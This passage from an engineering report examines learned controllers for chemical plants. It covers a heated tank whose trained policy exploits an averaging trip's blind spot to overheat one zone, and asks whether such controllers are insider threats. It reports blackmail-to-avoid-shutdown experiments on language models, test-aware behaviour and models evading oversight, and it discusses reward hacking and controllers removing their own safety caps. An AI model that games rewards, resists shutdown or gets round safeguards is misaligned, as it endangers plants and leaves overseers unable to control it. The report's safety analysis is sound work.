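Each degree of imbalance saves 0.2 kW, as it did with the first product. The training program can find this saving without any information about the trip or its weakness, because each small step towards a hotter zone B scores slightly better than the last. The policy stops at $x = 20$, where heater B reaches its cap. Zone A is then at 60 °C and zone B at 100 °C, and the heaters draw 216 kW. The average is exactly 80 °C, so the trip does not activate while the liquid in zone B decomposes.

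With PID control, each zone could have its own loop, and zone B's loop would reduce the heat as soon as that zone rose above 80 °C. As *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes, when a learned agent replaces such a loop, the reward "must carry everything the error signal previously carried". The tank's reward carries only the average of the two zones' errors.

Equal insulation would not fully solve the problem. If both zones lost 2.0 kW per degree, the power would be 220 kW for every value of $x$. Training would then not favor equal or unequal temperatures, so the final temperatures could depend on the random numbers used to start training.

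The engineers can close the gap by giving each zone its own trip, which cuts both heaters if that zone reaches 90 °C. A policy retrained with these trips might settle just below the limit, as it did with the penalty at 85 °C. Small disturbances would then probably cause many false trips, but the liquid would not decompose. The new trips work because they measure the temperature that causes the decomposition. A smaller gap could remain if, for example, a layer of liquid next to the heater became much hotter than the liquid around the thermometer.

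### When demands fall in the trip's blind spot

The accident rates calculated earlier for the tank depend on the assumption that the trip is no more likely to fail during a demand than at any other time. Training can make this assumption false even if the trip is in perfect working order.

Suppose that, for the controller that causes ten demands a year, one demand in a hundred comes from an imbalance between the zones, which the averaging trip cannot detect. The other 99 raise the average, and the trip responds unless it has a hidden fault. The engineers then continue training on a simulator that includes the trip. As before, the policy learns to avoid whatever sets off the trip, here 99 of every 100 demands, but training does not penalize the remaining one.

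| | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Demands a year | 10 | 0.1 |
| Demands a year in the blind spot | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accidents a year if failures were independent | 0.0090 | 0.00048 |
| Accidents a year with the blind spot | 0.109 | 0.1 |

The further training reduces accidents by only about 8 per cent, because nearly all of them were already happening in the blind spot. Assuming independence, we would calculate that it makes accidents about 19 times rarer. An owner who judged the controller by how often it set off the trip would see a large improvement.

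These estimates are favorable to the controller because they assume that further training leaves the blind spot as rare as before. But the imbalance saves 4 kW, so a controller that exploits its reward would hold the imbalance all day.

Safety engineers already allow for common causes of failure, such as a fire that disables both the controller and the trip. In this case the trip still works, and it shares no cable, sensor or software with the controller. Their failures coincide because training has removed the demands that the trip could respond to and left only those it could not. Separate trips for the two zones could respond to the remaining 0.1 demands a year, which would reduce the accident rate to 0.00048 a year, provided that the new trips had no blind spots of their own.

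### Searches that found unlisted states

In *Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences*, Chen, Poskitt and colleagues (2019) tried automated search on two physical testbeds built for security research, a small working water-treatment plant called SWaT and a scaled-down water-distribution network. They trained a model on records of normal operation, seven days from the plant and fourteen from the network. A program then used the model to search for commands that would push a chosen sensor outside its safe range, and tried them on the equipment.

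The search reached 27 unsafe states involving flow, pressure, tank levels and customers' supply. Six of those in the treatment plant were missing from a set of attacks that experts had compiled by hand. In a smaller trial without the plant model, random commands reached only nine of the 27, so the model evidently helped a good deal.

But people had already defined each unsafe state, because the program started with a list of sensors and their safe ranges. The search only had to find a way to reach those states. The experts' set also included kinds of attack that the search did not consider. When all the expert-written checks on the treatment plant were active, the search could not reach any unsafe state undetected. With only the physics-based checks active, it reached two. The experts had therefore missed some attacks, but the checks they wrote from their knowledge of the plant still caught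 them.

For the Brunel University London doctoral thesis *Improving resilience in chemical plant under cyberattack by adversarial reinforcement learning*, Smith (2025) trained agents to attack a customised version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. They most often forced a shutdown in just under three minutes, and some disrupted the plant in as little as 25 seconds. Agents trained to defend the plant only occasionally kept it running longer.

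The attacking agents in Smith's thesis tended to cause a shutdown whatever goal they were given. The thesis is therefore weak evidence for hidden states, since a shutdown is the most visible outcome available and usually means that the protection has worked. The result is more consistent with Krotofil and colleagues' warning about crude attacks. A search tends to find the easiest way to score well, which for these agents was a shutdown and for the tank's controller is an imbalance that saves power.

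### Surprises in service

Controllers in real buildings have also used plant behaviour that their operators had not. In 2018, Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the energy savings rose from 12 to around 30 per cent over nine months. The operators were surprised that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

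This was a pleasant surprise, and it happened even though the engineers had deliberately narrowed the system's operating range and added eight safety mechanisms, including a second check of every command by the local control system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that establishes it. That matters little here, since Gamble and Gao describe a search over possible actions for the one that uses the least energy.

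The trials with Trane, which the survey does count, saved 9 and 13 per cent. They also include a real case that resembles the tank's averaging trip. The water leaving the cooling plant was supposed to be no warmer than 45 °F (about 7 °C), as measured by a sensor in the main supply pipe. Each chiller also had its own sensor, and one read 2 °F higher than the main sensor. The controller therefore set that chiller to 47 °F, which put the main sensor's reading exactly at the limit.

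Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the controller discovered. If the main sensor was accurate, they are right, because the old setting had wasted energy by overcooling the water. But the difference between the two sensors' readings doesn't show which sensor is wrong. If the main sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the same behaviour would have produced water above the limit, and the check would still have passed.

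Luo and colleagues also describe how hard it was to write down what the controller must not do. The building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but had never needed to list them all. The final configuration had 59 limits on commands and 24 on measurements. The mistakes the researchers report were limits that were too tight, which they noticed because the controller sometimes had no permitted command left or could not use settings that the old system used. A missing limit causes neither symptom, so it would be much harder to notice.

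### Rewards that leave something out

The simplest example of a missing limit comes from a simulator of industrial cooling plants. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) includes an introductory exercise with no constraints, in which the best policy is to run no chillers because that uses the least energy.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler version of this problem in a controller for the valves that send chilled water to a hotel's air-conditioning units. The reward function has a term that could reward the controller for using less energy than a target. The team set this term to zero because it would have rewarded closed valves even as the rooms became uncomfortable. No guest was at risk, since the controller has so far run only in shadow mode, in which the system records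 its commands but doesn't carry them out.

In other projects, the reward formula has a visible gap, although nobody has reported harm from it. The reward in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) counts discomfort as zero whenever the building is empty, whatever the temperature. That is sensible for comfort, but the controller would lose no comfort score if a pipe froze in the empty building at night. The study's trained controller had no comfort violations, but that result presumably excludes the hours when the building was empty.

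*AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection of such cases, distinguishes flaws in the reward from training environments with too few constraints, but acknowledges in its discussion of reward hacking that the boundary is fuzzy. The tank case falls on that boundary because the engineers could fix it either by correcting the reward or by adding a trip for each zone.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) shows how to correct the reward. Its comfort penalty adds up the error in each of eight zones separately, so a room that is too hot cannot make up for one that is too cold. Suppose the tank's reward did the same, with a penalty of 1 for each squared degree of error and 0.5 for each kilowatt. An imbalance of $x$ degrees would then change the score by $-2x^2 + 0.1x$, and the highest-scoring imbalance would fall from 20 degrees to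 0.025 degrees. An intruder would ignore the reward, so only the additional trips would stop both the controller and an intruder.

### Where training is the weaker search

Plants spend very little time in dangerous states, so their records contain few examples of them. A controller may learn little about the effects of its own commands even from records of ordinary operation. In the Trane buildings, the old rule-based system had used many of the same settings so consistently that early models predicted energy use from the other data alone. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on records from when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from the old system.

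Chen, Poskitt and colleagues may have had the same problem. Their search came close to the level limits of several tanks but never crossed them, and they suggest that the records contained too little information about how those levels change.

Simulators can fill in for missing measurements, but that is where they are least reliable. Ali and colleagues built their first simulator from the hotels' records. Hot rooms tend to have open valves, and on some units the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use also fell as the valve opened, whereas in the records the two rose together. The researchers added corrections, then abandoned the simulator and had the controller learn from recorded operation.

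A faulty simulator can make training miss a harmful state, but it can also create a new one. If engineers had checked the tank's simulator only on days when the zones were a few degrees apart, they might have swapped the two insulation figures without noticing. The controller would then learn to overheat zone A instead of zone B, which would waste 4 kW in the real tank instead of saving it, and the averaging trip would still not respond.

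Intruders can also learn from sources that training doesn't normally use. Krotofil and colleagues note that accident reports are a good starting point, since a process that has failed by accident can probably be made to fail in a similar way. Regulatory filings describe safety systems, and engineering diagrams show what causes shutdowns. Without training a controller, a competent engineer could find the blind spot from one line in the tank's design file stating that the trip averages two thermometers. The file that a CCE team assembles in Phase 2 would probably contain that line.

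The two kinds of search therefore lead to different places:

| Dangerous state of the tank | Intruder looking for damage | Training that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overfull tank | Obvious, but the float switch prevents it | Avoids it, because the wrong level costs score |
| Both zones above 95 °C | Obvious, but the trip acts first | Avoids it, because the average is wrong |
| Zone A at 60 °C, zone B at 100 °C | Finds it if he learns how the trip works | Settles there, because it saves 4 kW |
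| Heater relay worn out by constant switching | Possible, if he can stay for months | Can cause it, because switching costs nothing |

### When an intruder would miss the state

An intruder would miss the imbalance between the tank's zones only if he lacked the trip's design and had no way to search for the imbalance himself. It is becoming harder to assume that he couldn't search. Chen, Poskitt and colleagues needed only one or two weeks of normal operating data for their models, and they note that someone could in principle collect such data from network traffic. An intruder who steals the tank's simulator could also run the owner's training program with his own reward.

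The claim that an intruder would not find a harmful state is more plausible when the state depends on something nobody has written down. The 2 °F difference between the sensor readings in the Trane building was not part of any design, and recalibration could remove it at any time. A controller that works with the plant every day can adapt to it. An intruder who relies on documents and a short visit would probably miss it, though one who studied months of sensor records might find it.

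Training does not find every harmful state that an intruder would miss. The controller must be able to bring the plant into that state, and the state must score at least as well as the safe alternatives on the training objective. The simulator must also represent the state well enough, unless the controller keeps learning on the plant itself.

An intruder may also have no reason to look for such a state. Freeman and colleagues expect adversaries to prefer easy and familiar attacks, and an intruder who wants to wreck the tank gains nothing from saving 4 kW. A CCE team that imagines the intruder's plans in Phase 3 could overlook the imbalance for the same reason. The team could find the blind spot without imagining an attacker if it asked Koelemij's question of whether independent protection would be sufficient.

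## Whether the insider-threat model fits

CCE assumes an adversary who breaks in. Security agencies use a different model, the insider threat, for employees and contractors, whom an organisation lets in on purpose. That model seems to fit a learned controller more naturally, since the owner installed the controller and gave it command of the heaters.

### What makes someone an insider

The US National Insider Threat Task Force defines an insider threat as one posed by "someone who misuses or betrays, wittingly or unwittingly, their authorized access" to a government resource. This definition concerns harm to national security. A chemical company would need the wider definition in NIST's glossary entry for *insider threat*, which covers harm to an organisation's operations and assets.

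CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. It divides unintentional threats into negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, and accidents, such as opening an infected attachment. Intentional threats come from people who want personal gain or have a grievance. CISA also lists "indirect" third-party threats, which are generally system flaws that expose resources to someone else. This category comes closest to treating equipment as a threat, but even here the flaw matters because of what a person might do with it.

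The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a narrower definition for nuclear sites. In the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), an insider is an individual with authorised access who could commit, or help someone else commit, a criminal or intentional unauthorised act. Insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders:

- Access to the areas, equipment, computers and information they need for their work.
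- Authority to carry out operations, and sometimes to direct other employees.
- Knowledge of the facility, which may be enough to get round its protection.

The tank's controller has some access, authority and knowledge. It has access to four measurements and three commands, but not to the trip. It has authority in the IAEA's sense because operating the pump and heaters is its assigned job, although it can't give anyone orders. Its knowledge is whatever training built into the policy, which may include the effect of the trip but not where the trip is or who tests it.

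The IAEA adds that insiders can choose the weakest target and the best moment, or spread a malicious act over a long time, for example by repeatedly removing nuclear material in amounts too small for the instruments to detect. The controller that warmed zone B by 0.1 °C a night also stayed below an alarm threshold, although nobody had chosen that pace.

The US bodies' definitions count someone who does harm by mistake as an unwitting insider, whereas the IAEA uses the term for someone whom an adversary exploits without their knowledge. A tired technician who sets a valve wrongly is therefore unwitting only in the US sense.

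All of these definitions refer to people. Leaving that aside for now, they would classify the tank's possible controllers as follows:

| Controller | US "wittingly or unwittingly" | CISA's nearest type | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken, with a stuck thermometer | Unwitting | Accidental | Outside the categories, since nobody intends harm |
| Reward-exploiting | Unwitting | Accidental, but a poor match | Outside the categories, for the same reason |
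| Deliberately misaligned | Witting | Intentional, but without the usual motives | Insider adversary who uses stealth or deceit |
| Misled by an intruder's false readings | Unwitting | Accidental | Unwitting insider |

The reward-exploiting controller fits CISA's accidental type poorly because, judged by its reward, it has made no mistake. It isn't negligent either, because nobody gave it a rule about zone B to ignore.

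Some definitions of an insider could include a machine. IT Law Wiki quotes one in which an insider is an "entity inside the security perimeter" that uses its authorised access in a way its authorisers did not approve. It is debatable whether the tank's engineers approved of 95 °C in zone B, because they would have refused if asked, but they wrote the reward under which that temperature scores best. A badly designed sales bonus raises the same problem when staff earn it in ways that harm the company.

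### A human insider at Maroochy Shire

The best-known case of a human insider at a plant occurred in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia, in 2000. Abrams and Weiss (2008), in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, describe a man who had worked for the contractor that installed controls at the council's sewage pumping stations. After he left the firm, he applied for a job with the council and was rejected. Between late February and late April, he interfered with the pumping stations at least 46 times. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and a hotel's grounds. A court later sentenced him to two years in prison.

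By the time of the spills he no longer had permission to operate anything, so he falls outside the IAEA's definition and, on a strict reading, the Task Force's. CISA's definition covers him because it includes people who once had access and people who have knowledge.

The tank's controller is nearly his opposite, since it has permission to run the system and no grievance. Two ordinary precautions might have helped the council: noticing that a man with expert knowledge of the system had reason to be angry, and making sure that he could no longer reach it without permission. The first doesn't apply to the controller, which has no feelings to notice. Disconnecting the controller achieves the second, because it then has no way back to the heaters.

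People at Maroochy first looked for faults in the new equipment, but an engineer who monitored the system's traffic eventually concluded that a person was behind many of the problems. A security team at the tank might make the reverse mistake and look for a person first.

### The argument that AI models are insiders

In their June 2026 memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and two colleagues argue that AI models in high-stakes government work pose an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers and pursue goals of their own, and the fourth works at the AI Policy Network. The memorandum covers language models and the agents built on them. Its argument has three premises.

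First, these models have authorised access. The US Department of War has put AI models on classified networks, and its platform GenAI.mil has more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues also count an insider's "special understanding" of an organisation as a form of access, and think models are acquiring it.

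The second premise is that the models can take harmful actions. In research settings, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Some have also secretly sought wider permissions, lied about what they did or tried to disable oversight. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily mean models will do the same when deployed, but they think the capability alone justifies preparing for it.

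The third premise is that an insider need not be malicious, since the US definitions include people who do harm unwittingly. A model that discloses a secret therefore qualifies whether it does so by mistake or on purpose.

The first premise holds for the tank's controller, which has more direct access to physical equipment than a language model in an office. The third premise makes the argument too broad. If authorised access and the ability to do unintended harm are enough to make something an insider, an ordinary PID loop with badly chosen constants is one too. No one expects a security department to investigate PID loops, so "insider" needs a further condition to be a useful term.

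Writing about intelligence agencies, Graves (2026) argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that an AI system becomes a counterintelligence problem only when it has trusted access, some discretion, and enough influence to shape what the institution sees or believes, and its workings are hard to inspect. She classifies a model's wrong answer as an accuracy problem and a software vulnerability as a cybersecurity problem. The tank's controller has trusted access and chooses its own commands, but it can't influence what the operators see, so it doesn't meet her criteria, however badly it behaves. A controller that wrote its own incident log or cleaned up the readings before display could meet them.

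"Functionally indistinguishable" also describes the harm better than the countermeasures. Pistillo and colleagues list measures against human insiders that the government should adapt, including continuous vetting, monitoring, and intervening with people who seem to be heading toward a harmful act. For AI models, they recommend adversarial testing before use, continuous monitoring, and controls that prevent harm even when a model has evaded both. The second list has no counterpart to intervening with a troubled employee, so in practice the two kinds of insider call for partly different measures.

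They are right that existing rules leave a gap. Most of the US rules they examined define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel". CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive people. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the guide also warns that privileged insiders could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. In that case the insider damages the model. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes several security executives who would go further, including one who counts AI agents as insiders. Some of these executives sell products for managing AI agents' permissions.

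Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI models may be a greater risk than people because no insider programme covers them. This is plausible for a government office, but a chemical plant has other safeguards. No insider programme covers the heated tank's controller, but a float switch and a temperature trip still protect the tank from it, except in the trip's blind spot.

### What the blackmail experiments show

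Some of the evidence for harmful capability comes from experiments that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. As Graves recounts, researchers gave Anthropic's language model Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. The model wrote to him threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations. Most showed some tendency to blackmail, and in other set-ups some leaked confidential information.

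In one version of the test in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

These rates come from scenarios that researchers built to provoke such behaviour, with few other ways for the models to reach their goals. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of the behaviour in real deployments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises research on AI scheming more generally. It compares this research to 1970s studies of language in apes, which relied too much on anecdote and too readily attributed human traits to animals.

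Some findings suggest that tests could also understate the problem. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of cases when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate "near zero", according to Graves. But she also describes a technique that partly translates a model's internal activity into words. Its results suggested that two other Claude models suspected a test more often than they stated. A low blackmail rate is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it recognises the test.

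Anthropic's latest explanation for the blackmail is that the models had learned from decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off. Anthropic also found that training a model on the reasons for good behaviour worked much better than training it on examples. Neither finding applies to the tank's controller, which was not trained on text and can't process it. The controller also can't receive an email about a shutdown or send a threat.

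A narrow controller could in principle learn something about being switched off, but it might not learn to resist. Suppose the training simulator ended a run whenever the operators took over. Every term in the tank's reward is a penalty, so every second of operation scores below zero. With a weight of 0.5 on power, holding both zones at 60 °C scores about −70 a second because the heaters draw 140 kW. A shorter run collects fewer penalties, so the best policy would be to behave so badly that the operators switched the controller off at once. Engineers could reverse this incentive by adding a bonus of 100 for every second in service. They could predict which way such a controller would go from its reward formula, but not from the experiments with language models.

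### What an insider programme relies on

Organisations try to stop insiders by vetting people, looking for signs of trouble, deterring wrongdoing, encouraging colleagues to report it, dividing up sensitive tasks and restricting access. Some of these measures work better on a learned controller than on a person.

#### Vetting

The IAEA recommends checking a job applicant's identity, documents and trustworthiness, and rechecking trustworthiness during employment. The equivalent for a controller is testing. As Graves points out, testers can pause a model, copy it and examine it at scale, which no interviewer can do with an applicant. If the tank's policy depends only on its four present measurements, engineers could divide the range of each into 100 values and record the policy's commands for all 100 million combinations. A desktop computer could probably do this in minutes. The engineers would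 still need a model of the plant to know which commands lead to harm. A controller that reads text has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

Engineers can also do the equivalent of an identity check by comparing a digital fingerprint of the running policy with that of the one they tested. Employers vet people repeatedly because they may fall into debt or become resentful. A fixed policy doesn't change in these ways, but it still needs retesting because the plant around it changes, and last year's tests may no longer cover the conditions it meets.

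#### Signs of motive

CISA's *Insider Threat* describes assessing whether a person of concern has the "interest, motive, and ability" to do something destructive. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives. None of these applies to the tank's controller. If the controller is exploiting its reward, the written reward plays a part similar to a motive. A mistaken controller has nothing comparable, since its error may come from a faulty thermometer reading.

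Behaviour is a better starting point. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) says programmes are designed to "detect anomalous behavior, not to monitor people". A controller's behaviour is easy to record, but the reward-exploiting controller overheats zone B from its first day, so there is no earlier record without the overheating to compare against.

#### Deterrence

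The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to stop if he is likely to be identified. A fixed policy doesn't respond to the risk of being identified, so announcing more inspections would have no effect on the tank. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* reports that CISA's guide recommends working directly with people who may be moving towards harm and intervening early, which a manager can't do with a fixed policy.

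Penalties in training resemble deterrence more closely. Holding zone B at 95 °C saves 7 kW, which is worth 3.5 points a second at a weight of 0.5. If a simulated inspection catches the overheating with probability $q$ in any second and costs the policy $F$ points each time, the overheating stops paying when

$$qF > 3.5$$

With an inspection in one second out of a hundred, the penalty $F$ must exceed 350. But if the simulated inspector reads only the average temperature, $q$ is zero and no penalty is large enough, just as no penalty would deter an employee who is certain that nobody will look.

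#### Reporting by colleagues

*Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a leaflet from the US Defense Information Systems Agency, says employees often fail to report warning signs because they lack training or don't want to turn in a co-worker. Operators probably feel less loyalty to software, as the phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest. But those calls were about valve movements that the company came to see as improvements, and operators who have learned to trust a controller whose actions look strange may stop calling. Other controllers on the same process won't report anything unless engineers have built them to.

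#### Separation of duties

Nuclear sites use a two-person rule so that nobody can carry out a sensitive task alone. An owner might copy this by requiring a second learned controller to approve any heater command above 110 kW. If the second is a copy of the first and receives the same measurements, it will approve everything the first proposes. Training it separately doesn't help if it has the same reward, because it will also favour a hot zone B. Two people usually differ in their interests and judgement. To get the same benefit, engineers would have to give the second controller a different objective, or replace it with an ordinary formula that limits each zone's temperature.

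The people around the controller can divide their duties in the usual way. For example, one engineer might write the reward, and another who had no part in writing it might choose the tests.

#### Least privilege and withdrawal of access

Least privilege means giving each user only the access a task requires. It suits a controller better than a person, because a technician who enters the control room to adjust one heater can reach everything else in the room, while the controller has authority to issue only three commands.

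Withdrawing access is also simpler for a learned controller than for a human insider. When someone leaves involuntarily, CISA advises removing physical and remote access, recovering equipment and preventing unescorted visits, according to Security Today. The same article cites research in which insider incidents took an average of 81 days to contain. The tank's operators can return to ordinary control in moments once they decide to, but zone B can go from 60 °C to 90 °C in 35 minutes at full power, so most of the danger lies in the time before they decide. Someone also has to run the tank afterwards, perhaps when nobody on the shift has done it by hand for years.

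### One policy at many sites

A company can install the same learned policy at 50 plants, but it can't employ the same person at all of them at once. Even if the average harm is the same, a shared policy is more likely to cause harm at many plants together.

Suppose a faulty software update makes zone A's thermometer misread at 50 identical tanks on the same morning. If each tank has a human operator, each operator has a 1 per cent chance of responding wrongly, independently of the others. If copies of one learned controller run all the tanks instead, the policy they share has a 1 per cent chance of responding wrongly to this fault.

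| | 50 separate operators | 50 copies of one policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tanks that go wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that none goes wrong | 60.5% | 99% |
| Chance that four or more go wrong | 0.16% | 1% |
| Chance that all 50 go wrong | Practically zero | 1% |

The company with copies is more likely to have a morning without an accident. But it also has a one in a hundred chance of losing every tank at once, which could be far worse than 50 separate accidents over several years if the tanks supply the same customers or rely on the same emergency service.

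Insiders who act together normally have to recruit one another and communicate, which leaves evidence for investigators. Copies of a policy can act the same way without any contact. They will even repeat a fault at a site where it brings no benefit. If one tank were better insulated in zone A, the copied policy could still overheat zone B there, and would waste 7 kW instead of saving it.

Copies do have one advantage, since the owner can treat the first failure as a warning about every other site. If dangerous conditions arise independently at each of 50 tanks, once in ten years on average, and the policy always mishandles them, the first accident will come after about ten weeks on average. If the owner then pauses all the copies, there may be only one accident. An owner who treats the first accident as a local equipment fault will have about five accidents a year.

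On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published similar advice, a set of voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. The practices include pausing similar agents after an incident and investigating whether their controls failed in the same way, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

Owners can also pool the operating records of identical controllers. A claim of 0.1 demands a year would need 30 years of operation without a demand to support it, which 50 tanks would accumulate in about seven months. But if those months fell in a mild summer, the records would contain no evidence of how the controllers would perform in the first hard frost, which might reach every site in the same week.

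A human insider also becomes more dangerous, because someone who could damage one tank by hand could damage all 50 by altering the training data or the policy file before the company distributes it.

### Insider, unwitting insider or faulty equipment

"Faulty equipment" best describes the mistaken controller, and the remedies are repair and better testing. Calling it an unwitting insider is correct under the US definitions but wouldn't change what a maintenance engineer does. If an intruder is falsifying the thermometer's reading, the IAEA's meaning of "unwitting insider" fits exactly, and it directs attention to the intruder.

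The reward-exploiting controller is harder to classify. Safety engineers use the term "systematic failure" for a fault that comes from the design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. The term is accurate, and a plant that already looks for systematic failures may need no other. But "faulty equipment" on its own could lead a technician to look for a broken part, and every part of the tank would pass inspection. Of the three labels, "unwitting insider" in the US sense is the closest, because it leads an investigator to ask how permitted commands add up to harm and which check fails to detect it. However, it suggests the wrong remedies. Awareness training and disciplinary rules are useless for a controller, so engineers have to change the reward, the limits or the trip.

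A deliberately misaligned controller would be an insider in nearly every respect. It would have authorised access and knowledge, and would knowingly use them against its operators. It would differ from a human insider only in lacking a human body and the motives on the IAEA's list.

The US agencies have nevertheless given such behaviour a separate category. National Law Review reports that the agencies' new practices define an "SI (super intelligence) control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. One example is manipulating physical actuators without authorisation. If an attacker caused the action, for instance by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, the agencies treat it as instructed and not primarily as a control incident. They therefore distinguish between an agent that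 departs from its task and one that an adversary exploits, much as the IAEA distinguishes between an insider adversary and an unwitting insider.

An insider programme would need a change before it could handle a deliberately misaligned controller. Deterrence might begin to work, because a controller that plans could account for the risk of discovery. For the same reason, it might behave well while engineers vetted it.

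## Which defences against an intruder still work against the controller

The tank's float switch cuts the pump's power regardless of how well the controller behaved when engineers vetted it. Other defences depend more on who is sending the commands. A CCE team could identify them by analysing the heated tank twice, once for an intruder and once for the learned controller, and comparing the results.

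### The tank analysed twice

The high-consequence events, an overfilled tank and liquid above 90 °C in either zone, are the same both times.

The next step is to look for "unverified trust", which means technology, procedures or suppliers that the organisation relies on without checking. Software updates are a common example. Freeman and colleagues cite the Havex campaign of 2014, in which intruders altered update packages for industrial equipment and so reached machines that had no internet connection. With a learned controller, the owner also trusts that the training data are representative, that the simulator's physics is right, that the reward includes everything that matters, and that each new version of the policy is as safe as the last. An intruder could corrupt the data, simulator, reward or policy, but each can also be flawed when no intruder is involved.

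| What the team produces | For an intruder | For the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| High-consequence events | Overfilled tank; either zone above 90 °C | The same |
| Unverified trust | Suppliers' updates, remote connections, staff with passwords | Training data, simulator, reward, policy updates |
| Access | A route to the engineering workstation | Engineers provided it at installation |
| Actions | Altered commands, limits or alarm settings | Permitted commands to the pump and heaters |
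| Timing | A moment he chooses | Every second in service |
| Trigger | His own signal, a date or a plant state | A plant state |
| Critical needs | The trip's design, heater data, a password | Almost nothing after training |
| Tripwires on those needs | May reveal him as he collects them | Stay silent |

The simplest automatic trigger in the CCE documents is a date. A more elaborate one, the state trigger, starts an attack when the process reaches a particular condition, and an intruder may need an expert to design it. The tank's policy already bases every command on the level, temperatures and outflow, so a dangerous response to some rare combination of these would work much like a state trigger that nobody designed.

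The owner could move the tripwires to the controller's development by logging every change to the reward, the simulator and the training data. The log might expose an intruder who tampered with them. But if the engineers left the zone temperatures out of the first draft of the reward, the log would not record that omission as a change.

### Protect

The float switch stops both actors, but the average-temperature trip doesn't reliably stop either of them from overheating zone B.

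Idaho National Laboratory (INL) calls devices like the float switch engineered controls. The term belongs to cyber-informed engineering, INL's programme for designing plants so that a cyberattack cannot cause unacceptable physical damage. According to INL's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* (2025), engineered controls act "at the physical and algorithmic levels", whereas ordinary cybersecurity defends the digital layer. INL released its *Engineering Controls Database* in January 2026 to supply clear examples. The definition may still be settling. *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Lampe, 2026), a presentation on NIST's website, includes the definition among six themes, along with a gap in NIST's own families of controls.

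Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, describe three types of engineered control, and the tank could have all of them:

- Direct replacement puts a physical mechanism in place of digital logic. A float valve like the one in a toilet cistern could keep the tank full, and the controller would no longer need authority over the level.
- A redundancy mechanism combines physical and digital logic. If engineers wired a thermostat in series with heater B, the heater would run only when both the controller and the thermostat allowed it.
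- A boundary mechanism enforces a physical threshold, as the float switch does.

Neither an intruder on the control network nor the controller could override these controls, because the controls don't receive messages. They are harder to apply on a large scale. Lampe and Gold note that engineers often design such controls for one specific situation, so an owner with 50 tanks might have to fit and test 50 thermostats.

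Algorithmic controls are weaker. Lampe and Gold recommend building defensive logic into the control program, but they warn that an attack on the program, for instance through a supplier, could still defeat it. The 110 kW cap on heater B has the same weakness if the vendor supplies it as software in the same package as the policy. An update could accidentally remove the cap by restoring the factory setting of 200 kW. A deliberately misaligned controller could also remove it if it had permission to edit its own settings. For motor drives, Lampe and Gold suggest considering models that engineers configure with physical switches on the device. A heater with such a switch would keep its power limit through any software update.

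The US defence department (DoD) cites an accident in which a security patch disabled a safeguard. The patch stopped the monitoring equipment in a large engineering oven at a NASA research facility, and the resulting fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside.

Engineers also have to decide how much to rely on each safeguard. For random faults, they often multiply the chances that successive independent safeguards fail. Suppose operators miss an alarm on the tank's average temperature one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in 200. If someone enters too high a target for both zones, the chance that neither safeguard stops the overheating is

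$$0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.0005$$

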